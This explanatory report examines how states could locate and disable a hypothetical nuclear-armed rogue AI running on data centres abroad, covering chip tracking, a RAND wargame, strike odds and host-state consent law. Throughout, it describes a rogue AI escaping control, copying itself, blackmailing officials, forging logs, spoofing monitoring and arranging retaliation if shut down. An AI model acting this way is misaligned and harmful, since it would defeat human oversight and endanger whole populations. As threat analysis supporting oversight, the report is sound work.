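# Striking a nuclear-armed rogue AI whose computers stand in another country

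## A nuclear-armed AI running on another country's computers

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control, in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. A nuclear-armed AI is a rogue AI that can launch nuclear weapons, or can credibly threaten to have them launched. The definition includes threats because an AI could coerce a country without access to a launch system, by deceiving or blackmailing the people with authority to launch. No AI is known to have had either ability. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) accessed systems in other countries without authorization, but this is not evidence that an AI could take control of a nuclear arsenal or withstand a determined attempt to switch it off.

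The scenario is hypothetical, and people differ on whether it deserves attention. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, sorts opinion about AI's future into three camps. One regards current AI as overhyped, and another regards it as powerful but manageable, like electricity. Only the third, which the report labels "autonomous power", expects that an AI might itself become a threat with goals of its own. Someone from the first two camps, told that an AI was threatening a city, would first ask which human was behind it, and a government would have to answer that question before striking anything.

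If a rogue AI controls nuclear weapons, the obvious remedy is to destroy or switch off the computers it runs on. Those computers may be in a country that did not build the AI and is not threatened by it.

### Four things that may lie in four countries

In an ordinary nuclear crisis, the weapons, the people who command them and the government responsible for them usually belong to the same country. With a rogue AI, the weapons may belong to one state and the AI's compute (its chips, data centres and power supply) may be in a second. The company that built the AI may have its headquarters in a third, and the people under threat may live in a fourth.

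Each location gives a different government leverage. The owner of the weapons can try to disconnect or disarm them. The company's home government can order the company to help. The host state, where the compute is located, can send in the police or cut the electricity. The threatened state may have none of these options and is the most likely to consider force. The striking state is whichever state considers or carries out an attack on the compute.

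A missile aimed at a rogue AI abroad could also easily hit property owned by a company from the striking state. Most developers of the most advanced AI rent their chips, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners*. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

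### Why strike the compute and not the weapons

A government has strong reasons to strike the AI's computers rather than the warheads. Nuclear powers spread their weapons across silos, submarines and aircraft so that no attacker can destroy them all at once. An attack that missed some could provoke the launch it was meant to prevent. The weapons' owner, already afraid of having lost control, would also see a foreign power attacking its deterrent in the middle of a crisis. Stopping the AI would leave the weapons in place and let humans decide again whether to use them.

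Large data centres are also hard to hide, and they keep growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

But the case for striking the computers has two weaknesses. Training a frontier model takes an enormous site, but running one copy takes only a small fraction of that site's computers, so an AI that has copied itself elsewhere could survive the loss of the site where it was trained. The AI might also have arranged for people or automatic systems to act if it stopped communicating, in which case destroying its computers would trigger the attack it had threatened.

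### Whether threats can move a rogue AI

All of this would matter less if a threat alone could make the AI back down. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that it could. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may stop working. The paper is inconsistent about how certain this is. Under a heading that says deterrence "might not make sense" against such an AI, they state without qualification that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce it.

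The paper's description of the AI as self-preserving offers a reply, because a system that tries to keep running has something to lose. A threat to its own computers might deter it even if a threat to bomb a city would not. But the threat would work only if the AI believed that giving in would save it. A government that had just faced nuclear blackmail would have strong reason to destroy the AI after it stood down, and the AI could work that out. If the AI had copies elsewhere, losing one site would also do it little harm.

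No experiment or historical case settles whether deterrence would work. Both sides rely on arguments about a kind of system that nobody has observed. It seems unwise to plan on deterrence working, though that doesn't mean it never could.

A limited attack on a human government can destroy some of its capability and warn it of what will follow if it does not change course. If the AI cannot be deterred, the warning has no effect, and a strike can be justified only by how much of the AI's power to use the weapons it removes, and for how long. Destroying half of the AI's computers as a warning would be pointless, or worse if the remaining half could still order a launch. Such a strike might frighten other host states into better behaviour, but that is a reason to punish the host, and self-defence does not permit punishment.

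### Why frontier compute stands abroad

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves some 18 per cent for everyone else. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Judging by these figures alone, an American government looking for a rogue AI would probably find it at home. Any other threatened state would likely find it abroad, quite possibly in the United States.

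The remaining share is still a lot of hardware because the total is so large. According to the Carnegie Endowment, companies and governments will put almost $1 trillion into data centres in 2026. In the United States they face limited grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition, while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

The best-known result is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in May 2025 in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*. The Emirati company G42 leads a group of American partners on the project, which the department described as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. At full size the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its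 biggest test yet*. Very little of it exists so far. The first 200 megawatts of its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, are almost finished, El Colombiano reports in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. The rest may differ from the original plan. After Iranian attacks in 2026, the Emirates began to reconsider how and where to build, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

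Companies can also use computers abroad by renting them. Cloud companies run data centres in many countries and sell access over the network, so a machine's location does not show who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this caution about its own data. Renting abroad has become more common because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded by legally renting American chips in places such as Malaysia. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian news site iG, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The institute expected 31 per cent by the end of 2027, but said this kind of access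 is hard to measure.

That forecast may already be out of date. In November 2026 the United States announced that data centres in third countries would need an American licence before supplying significant AI computing power to Chinese companies (The Straits Times, *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*). A data centre in Malaysia may therefore contain American chips, serve a Chinese customer and depend on a licence from Washington. The Malaysian government may know little about any of this. The trade minister told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

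The number of possible host countries is limited. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI development. A finished model could run in more countries.

### Three kinds of host

What a striking state can do depends heavily on its relations with the host.

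A consenting ally is a friendly state that agrees to the action on its soil, whether it shuts the site down itself or lets someone else do it. If an ally refuses, the striking state is in much the same legal position as if a non-allied state had refused.

A neutral host takes no side in the crisis. It may be unaware of the AI, doubt the evidence, or not want a foreign air force in its airspace. Neutrality also has a narrower legal meaning, which applies only during a war between states.

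A nuclear-armed rival with reason to suspect the striking state's motives could see a missile aimed at a data centre as the start of an attack on itself. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would be, but leave the question open.

These labels describe the relationship between the host country and the striking state, so the same site can fall into different categories depending on who strikes it. The Abu Dhabi campus, built with American partners, might count as a consenting ally's site for the United States, but the UAE would be unlikely to consent to a Chinese strike.

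### Sovereignty, force and self-defence

Sovereignty means that a state has the final say over what happens on its territory, even when foreigners own the property involved. If a government bombs an American company's servers in the United Arab Emirates, it attacks Emirati territory as well as American property.

The UN Charter, the founding treaty of the United Nations, builds on that idea. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to keep the peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. The Council can also authorise force. A host that validly consents to a strike on its soil has no complaint under Article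 2(4), as long as the strike stays within what it agreed to.

The hard case is a host country that refuses to allow a strike. The host has attacked nobody, though an AI on its territory has made a threat, perhaps without the host's knowledge. It is disputed whether Article 51 of the UN Charter allows force there, and how close a threat must come to an attack before a state may act in self-defence.

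A missile strike is clearly a use of force, but lawyers agree less about intrusion through a network. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access by a state does. Most Western states see a violation only if the operation causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with the work of government. Britain does not accept that a rule against violating sovereignty exists yet in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself. States would therefore disagree about whether copying data from a server is a violation. Shutting down a data centre would be a loss of function, so most states that accept the rule would probably regard it as a violation, even without physical damage.

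### An invented example with six sites

In an invented example, a nuclear-armed AI runs at six sites of equal size. Three are in an allied country that consents to action, two are in a neutral country and one is in a nuclear-armed rival.

If only what a strike disables can justify it, the striking state must first know how many sites, *k*, the AI needs to keep control of the weapons. The strike must leave fewer than *k* of the six sites running, so it has to disable at least 7 − *k*.

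| Sites the AI needs (*k*) | Sites to put out of action | Where they can be |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3, 2 or 1 | The ally alone |
| 2 or 3 | 5 or 4 | The ally and the neutral host |
| 1 | 6 | All three hosts, including the rival |

If the AI needs at least four sites, cooperation with the ally is enough, and nobody has to use force against an unwilling state. If it needs only one, disabling five sites does not end the threat, and the outcome depends on the rival.

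A single copy of a finished model needs so little hardware that the bottom row is a serious possibility. An AI that depends on thousands of copies working at once, for instance to keep many people deceived, would belong in a higher row. The striking state may not know which row applies. Closing the three allied sites first would be easiest legally and diplomatically, but it would warn the AI while the other three were still running.

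## Establishing who controls the AI and where it runs

A government has to establish who controls the AI and where it is running before asking another country to switch off a data centre, or attacking one. If the government is wrong about who controls the AI, it could bomb a country that is itself a victim, or treat a hostile government's attack as an accident. If it is wrong about the location, it could destroy someone else's computers and leave the AI running.

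### Who might be in control

The AI may be acting alone, or it may be working for the host state, a rival government that rented computers there, or a criminal or terrorist group that wants others to blame the AI. If people are behind it, governments can deter them, bargain with them or arrest them. Destroying the computers would leave those people free to try again by other means.

An AI acting alone is hard to tell apart from one that people control because everyone involved has a reason to mislead. A government that had used an AI to threaten a city could claim to have lost control of it. An AI acting alone could hire people, rent servers through a shell company and sign its messages with a human name. Payment records and login histories would help, but a capable AI or intelligence service could forge them.

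The AI's behaviour may be better evidence, though mainly when it obeys. If a government orders the AI to stop and it stops, that government had at least some control. If the AI carries on, it may be out of control, or the government may have given the order for show.

Control can also change during a crisis. An AI that began as a state's weapon may escape that state's control, and a host that was unaware of the AI may learn of it and decide within days to let it keep running. Any finding about control therefore needs a date. Such a finding is factual and does not settle whether a state is legally responsible for the AI's conduct.

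### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

No government has had to establish who controls a rogue AI or where it runs. The closest thing to a rehearsal is Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the sessions.

In each two-hour session, the players took the roles of the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. By the report's count, there were 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The proportion of officials varied a lot between groups. The third group had one official among its twelve members, while all eleven members of the fourth were officials.

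In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the American government does not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

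The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the AI spread further. Players thought the United States could not combine its responses to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI, since it could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

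Fear of further attacks made the players more willing to act aggressively, even while they were unsure who was responsible. A nuclear threat would presumably add to that pressure. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolation could also be useful abroad, because a host country can agree to isolate a site without accepting any accusation.

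The exercise is weak evidence for anything more precise. It had no fixed measure of outcome. Note-takers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts who had watched them then identified the judgements that decisions seemed to depend on. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables as the norm in wargaming. The scenario also pushed players towards the question of blame by withholding the culprit's identity in the first turn and inviting them to discuss it.

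Four runs are enough to show that experienced people can be torn between incompatible responses, but not how often a government would blame the wrong party or how long a real investigation would take. The organisers chose to put a week between the turns, then supplied the answer as a fact. A real government would have to work out the answer itself, and might have to act before it was sure. Everyone at the table also played an American official, so the exercise doesn't show how a host state would have judged the same evidence.

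### Chip records and inspections

To locate the AI, investigators would need to know where suitable chips are, which of them are running, and who is using them. Governments and companies developed many of the available methods for learning this in order to keep American chips out of China. Nobody has shown that these methods work against an AI that controls the machines under inspection.

Sales records are the easiest place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some directly and others through server makers and distributors, who supply a large and scattered network of resellers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, holds licence applications and shipping records. These records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not what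 is in a building today. Tracing a chip that a foreign company has resold may require that company's records and its government's help. A central register of chips and their owners has been proposed but does not yet exist.

Records can therefore help investigators choose where to look, and inspectors can then check what is there. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but inspectors normally need the host's permission to enter. They can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

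Video inspections cost less, but someone could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. A smuggler would need to obtain the technology to do this, whereas a rogue AI might be able to generate the fake itself.

### Asking the chip where it is

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of fibre away. Using several landmarks can narrow the area.

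The delay sets a maximum distance to the chip, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chip may be closer, because it can reply late or send its answer by a roundabout route. Avellar and Grunewald add that unusually fast private lines can make a chip seem closer than it is, and that anyone who takes over a landmark server can falsify the timings.

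This method, which *5G CATS* (2026) calls the state of the art, may be precise enough to show whether the computers are in Malaysia or China. A missile strike requires locating the right building, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low.

The method does not need the host government's permission, but the chip must be connected and respond. Nvidia says its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on a program that runs on the data centre's servers and reports to the company. An AI in control of those servers might switch the program off or feed it false data. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the tool can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its configuration has not been tampered with. Even the secret keys used in this check may not be safe from someone with physical access to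 the hardware. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and reports up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Monitoring covers a small but growing share of AI chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that many chips would draw about 200 megawatts, the planned size of just the first phase of Stargate UAE. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how the chips' location would be checked (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud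 esteri*, 2026).

American law may soon go further and require advanced chips sent abroad to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), so the law would not guarantee live location data.

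Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause in the bill stating that it does not require a kill switch for the chips. Even if the bill passes, it will not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself, so a site in China could be missing from the American records altogether.

### Finding which machines run the AI

Even a map of every chip would not show which ones the AI was using. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A list of possible sites is still better than none, so Hoefer goes too far in using this example to object to tracking chips at all.

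The company that runs the data centre is more likely to know who its users are. Its logs can show which customer rented which machines, when they were active and where their traffic went. They may not show what the customer was running, and the customer may be a shell company. If the AI has broken into the operator's systems, it may also have altered the logs, so investigators would want to compare them with outside records, such as a telecom company's traffic data or a bank's payment records.

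Access to these logs depends on who owns the operator. The US government can put legal pressure on an American cloud company at its headquarters, even if the servers are in the Gulf. If the operator is a local company, or the host's own government, the striking state would need cooperation or espionage. Routine outside audits of who receives computing power are still new, and Avellar and Grunewald describe them as relatively invasive.

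Investigators can use electricity consumption to check whether a data centre is active without relying on software inside it. A large site draws hundreds of megawatts and gives off heat that aircraft or satellites may detect without the host country's help. The local utility would have better figures, but the host controls access to them. Power use shows only that machines are busy, and it is a poor way to find small sites. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, which is easy to hide inside an ordinary data centre or factory. If one rack is enough to run a copy of the AI, investigators could find every large AI site in the world and still miss the site where a copy is running.

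### The chance of stopping all six sites

Suppose that investigators have found all six sites in the invented example, that each strike succeeds with probability 0.9, and that success at one site doesn't affect the others. The probability that all six succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times:

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If the AI needs only one surviving site, six strikes that are each very likely to work have only slightly better than even odds of ending the threat. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each strike would need a more than 98 per cent chance of success.

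A strike is more likely to succeed if the AI needs several sites at once. The table shows how the probability of leaving it with too few sites depends on where the striking state is prepared to act.

| Sites the AI needs | Ally only (3 sites) | Ally and neutral host (5 sites) | All six sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

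If the AI needs only one site, a copy keeps running in the rival country even after five perfect strikes. In the bottom row, adding the neutral host's two sites to the ally's three raises the chance of success from 0.73 to 0.99, which could tempt a frightened government to attack a neutral country as a precaution.

Cooperation also improves the odds. If the ally can switch off its own three sites with certainty, only three uncertain strikes remain, and the chance of stopping all six sites rises from 0.53 to 0.73.

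These figures assume that the strikes are independent, which they probably would not be. The whole target list might rest on the same mistaken intelligence, or every weapon might have the same fault. In the extreme case, the six strikes would either all succeed or all fail. The chance of complete success would then rise to 0.9, but the chance of complete failure would also rise, from one in a million to one in ten.

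If the first strike alerts the AI and it starts moving or defending its copies, the later strikes are less likely to succeed. Suppose the first strike still has a 0.9 chance of success but the other five drop to 0.7 each. The chance that all six succeed falls to about 0.15. This is a reason to act everywhere at once, which is difficult when three governments control the territory.

Unknown copies can only lower the chance of success, so 0.53 is an upper bound under the example's assumptions. If there is a 50 per cent chance that another working copy exists elsewhere, and this doesn't depend on how the strikes go, the chance of success falls to about 0.27. A government that has found six sites may have no good way of estimating how many it has missed.

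### What the striking state would have to show

Even a government that had correctly identified who controlled the AI and where it ran would have to convince others. The host country would want to know why its territory was a target, and other nuclear powers whether the story about a rogue AI was a pretext.

The American attack on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan shows how badly this can go. Cruise missiles destroyed the factory, in Khartoum, on 20 August 1998, less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The Clinton administration told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. It said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader.

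The administration's main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA source had collected near the plant. It said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Sudan denied the charge and asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed this and none went. Samples that the owner's experts took after the attack showed no trace of EMPTA, but this did not prove that it had never been there.

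Other parts of the case soon looked weak. Officials had first suggested that the plant made no medicines for sale, but it was an important supplier of them to Sudan. They also did not know at the time of the strike that the businessman Salah Idris had bought the plant months earlier. The United States froze his assets, then released them in 1999 after he sued. American officials continued to defend the strike, and what the plant was making is still disputed.

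A data centre would raise the same doubts about what it is used for and who controls it. Its machines may do ordinary work for thousands of customers, just as a chemical plant can make medicines, and its registered owner may not control them. A strike would also destroy much of the evidence, including the computer memory that could show what the machines were running.

The striking state would therefore need to collect its proof first. The most useful evidence would be records of the AI's attempts to reach the weapons, network data linking those attempts to a particular site, customer and payment records, and signs that the AI was still running there shortly before the attack. If possible, investigators should also save a copy of the AI for other countries' experts to examine in isolation. At least some of the evidence should come from sources the striking state does not control, to avoid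 the weakness of a single soil sample.

Showing the evidence early is risky because the AI may be able to read the host government's messages, and a rival may learn how the striking state gathers intelligence. The striking state can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files before the strike. A hash is a short code calculated from the files' contents. It reveals nothing useful about them, but it will not match if anyone later changes them. When the striking state releases the files, others can check that it had them before it attacked, though they would still have to judge whether the contents were true.

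## Asking the host state to act or to consent

A government with good evidence that a nuclear-armed AI is running in another country can ask that country to switch it off. The law on such requests comes from disputes about mines, rebels and terrorists. No government is known to have made such a request about a rogue AI, so advice on how to word and time one is based on argument rather than experience.

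### Why a shutdown is better than a strike

When a host state's own police or engineers shut down a data centre, no state uses force against another, so Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not apply. There is also no missile that a nuclear-armed neighbour could mistake for the start of a war. Staff can leave before the shutdown, and the machines survive as evidence. If the accusation turns out to be wrong, their owner can have them back.

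A shutdown can still fail. Large data centres have backup power, so they may keep running after the grid connection is cut. An AI that controls a building's doors and alarms could delay the police, and it may have bribed or blackmailed local officials. The host might also switch off the machines but secretly keep a copy of the AI. A shutdown, like a strike, could also trigger whatever the AI had arranged to happen if it went offline.

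The striking state would therefore want to check the result. A fall in the site's heat output would suggest that the machines had stopped, but only inspectors could look for copied files.

### Making the request

The AI may be able to read the host's messages and imitate its officials' voices, so an envoy should deliver the request in person to the head of government or a few ministers.

The host needs to know which buildings to shut down and why it should believe the accusation. The addresses are easy to give, but the evidence may expose intelligence sources. The striking state can reasonably show less of it when it asks for less. A host might disconnect a building for a day based on a briefing, since it can reconnect it the next morning, but permitting a missile strike based on the same briefing would be reckless.

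| Request | Cost to the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the site from outside networks | Customers lose service | The AI keeps running and may have a hidden connection |
| Cut all power, including backups | Customers lose service and perhaps data | Evidence in the computers' memory disappears |
| Admit inspectors | Foreigners enter a sensitive building | Inspection is slow, and the AI may deceive them |
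| Permit a strike | Foreign force on its soil, possibly deaths | Nobody can undo it, and it destroys evidence |

It makes more sense for the host to disconnect the site before inspecting it, because inspection, though it sounds like the mildest request, would warn the AI while it was still connected. The host could also let the striking state disable the machines over the network. Its permission would avoid the argument Kurosaki describes about when an uninvited intrusion violates sovereignty.

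No rule fixes how long the host should have to respond. Suppose the AI has threatened to launch in 24 hours, and the striking state needs six hours to carry out an attack once it gives the order. The striking state can give the host at most 18 hours, less a margin for error. If the host needs 20 hours to get its police into the building, it will miss the deadline even if it is willing to act. If the AI hasn't said when it will launch, the striking state has less excuse for a short deadline.

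Unlike a flat no, a counter-offer from the host state may not count as a refusal. Under *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a host is not "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack merely because it prefers a method that the attacked state dislikes, as long as that method works. By that standard, a host that insists on cutting the power itself has not refused, provided that this stops the AI. Graham drew up the manual's rules with legal experts from Europe, North America and Israel. The manual is not binding, and some states reject parts of it.

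A request for more evidence is not a refusal unless the host is using it to stall. Silence is harder to interpret because the AI may have blocked the reply. The envoy should agree with the host on a second way to reply and explain what the striking state will assume if it hears nothing.

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, lists factors for judging a state that uses force on another state's territory. These include whether the striking state preferred to act with the host's consent, whether it asked the host to deal with the threat, and whether it reasonably assessed the host's control and capacity. A written record of the request and the reply would help the striking state answer those questions later.

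Graham's manual says that a striking state must normally seek the host's consent first, unless asking would be futile or self-defeating. In 2011 the United States raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan without telling the Pakistani government. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said afterwards that the Pakistanis might have alerted the targets. A government that thought an AI was reading the host's messages could likewise argue that asking would alert the AI. But the manual also says that a host cannot be unwilling or unable to stop something it does not know about, which is hard to reconcile with striking without telling it. Unless the AI has compromised the host's leaders themselves, meeting them privately is usually a better response to the risk of a leak than not asking.

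### What the host owes other states

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 people. In the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. But it held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

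The court relied partly on a state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It also cited "elementary considerations of humanity". Albania's responsibility did not depend on who had laid the mines, so a host state could hardly delay acting until investigators had settled whether an AI or a person was behind a nuclear threat.

The duty depends on the state's knowledge. The court refused to assume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory, so it looked for circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. When the court's experts tested a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, they could see and hear it from one of the lookout posts.

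An AI in a commercial data centre would be much harder to notice, because its machines would look as busy as any others. The host may know nothing about it until the envoy arrives. After that, it cannot plead ignorance if the evidence is sound. The court also held that a state asked to explain such an event cannot just reply that it knows nothing, and may have to say what it has done to find out. Malaysia's admission that it does not know who is importing American chips would be acceptable at first, but Malaysia would eventually have to say more.

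What the host must do depends on how much time it has. Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the court thought this was enough time to warn them. It accepted that if the mines had been laid only the night before, it might have been impossible to warn all shipping. Similarly, a host with two hours might not have time to search a data centre, but it could still order the operator to disconnect it.

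Albania's breach did not entitle Britain to sweep Albanian waters without consent. After the explosions, Britain announced that it would sweep the channel for mines, and Albania refused to allow this in its waters. Britain then gave two days' notice of the sweep. Albania protested and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters counted as the channel. The Royal Navy swept anyway and cut 22 mines. The court found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, although it treated Albania's failure to do its duty and its slow replies as extenuating circumstances.

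Britain had defended the sweep as self-help and as a way to secure evidence. It was not trying to stop an attack in progress, so the judgment does not settle what a state may do about a continuing nuclear threat. But the judgment does show that a host's failure to do its duty is not enough to justify force. According to Graham's manual, too, such a failure makes the host responsible under international law but is not itself an armed attack.

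States also disagree about whether the duty applies to cyber operations. In 2015, a UN group of government experts included a version of it among its voluntary norms. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat it as law, while Britain and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support a binding rule. In a statement that Graham quotes, Brazil says that a host should act in good faith and within its capabilities. If the host fails, Brazil says, the victim may seek remedies only by peaceful means.

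Some governments may resist the cyber rule partly because a broad duty could force them to monitor every network in the country. A host state that has the address of one building would have much less to do, and the harm it must help prevent is a nuclear explosion. Even a government that rejects the cyber rule would struggle to argue that it owed the threatened state nothing.

### When consent is valid

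A host that cannot shut the site down may let the striking state attack it. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an attack within the limits of the host's valid consent does not wrong the host. The host cannot consent for other states, so a country whose airspace the missile crosses must give its own permission.

Consent has to come from the host's government, and the host's own law determines who can speak for it. Who has that authority can be unclear even when no AI is involved. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, lawyers questioned whether the island's Governor General had the power to invite American forces. According to Graham's manual, an armed group cannot consent to force on a state's territory, even if it controls the area. A cloud company cannot consent either, even for servers it owns.

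The host state must actually consent. The striking state cannot presume consent just because any sensible government would have agreed. Consent can be secret and needs no particular form, but a telephone call would be a poor way to give it because an AI could imitate a minister.

Mistakes and fraud can also make consent invalid. If the striking state names the wrong building or fakes the evidence, the host can later say that it never validly agreed. Other governments would have reason to be suspicious of a claim of consent, since the Soviet Union claimed that the local governments had invited its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

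Consent is void if the striking state obtains it by threatening officials or by unlawfully threatening force. Otherwise, a powerful country could frighten a weaker one into giving up its legal protection. Suppose an envoy tells the host, "Let us strike, or we will strike anyway." If a strike without consent would be unlawful, so is the threat, and any consent it produces is void. The striking state doesn't need consent if the strike would be lawful without it. An ultimatum therefore adds nothing to the legal case, though it may persuade the host to cut the AI's power.

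The host state can attach conditions to its consent, such as limiting the strike to one building or a particular hour, or requiring time for staff to leave. It also decides whether a breach of those conditions ends its consent. It cannot authorise anything it could not lawfully do itself. If its police could empty the building and cut the power, human rights law would be very unlikely to let them bomb it with people inside, and the host's consent would not let a foreign air force do so either.

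The host can also withdraw its consent at any time without giving a reason. Graham's manual allows a reasonable period for foreign troops to leave, but that doesn't help when a missile is already in flight. The two governments should agree on how late the host can call off the strike and how the striking state will verify a cancellation.

### When the AI threatens the host

The AI might threaten to destroy the host's capital if the host cooperates. A government that believes the threat might refuse to shut the site down, even if its engineers could do so within an hour.

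Ohlin (2022) argues that "unwilling" and "unable" need different justifications. An unwilling host is to blame for deliberately failing to act, which he treats as a form of recklessness or negligence, and this blame helps justify overriding its sovereignty. The blackmailed host has refused deliberately, but it is a victim of the AI, like the threatened state, and trying to save its own capital is hardly reckless or negligent. It is also not unable in the usual sense, because it has the forces and the control of territory to act.

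A host state's innocence does not necessarily protect its territory. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, argues that a state can in principle act in self-defence on the territory of a host that has done nothing wrong. Graham's manual likewise treats the host's failure to stop the attacks as the critical fact, whatever the reason. On either view, the host's innocence affects how the striking state should treat it more than whether that state may strike. Those who reject the unwilling-or-unable doctrine would not allow the strike.

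The striking state cannot treat the host's refusal as consent, even if it is sure that the host would have agreed without the threat. The law disregards consent given under duress, but it has no rule that treats a coerced refusal as consent.

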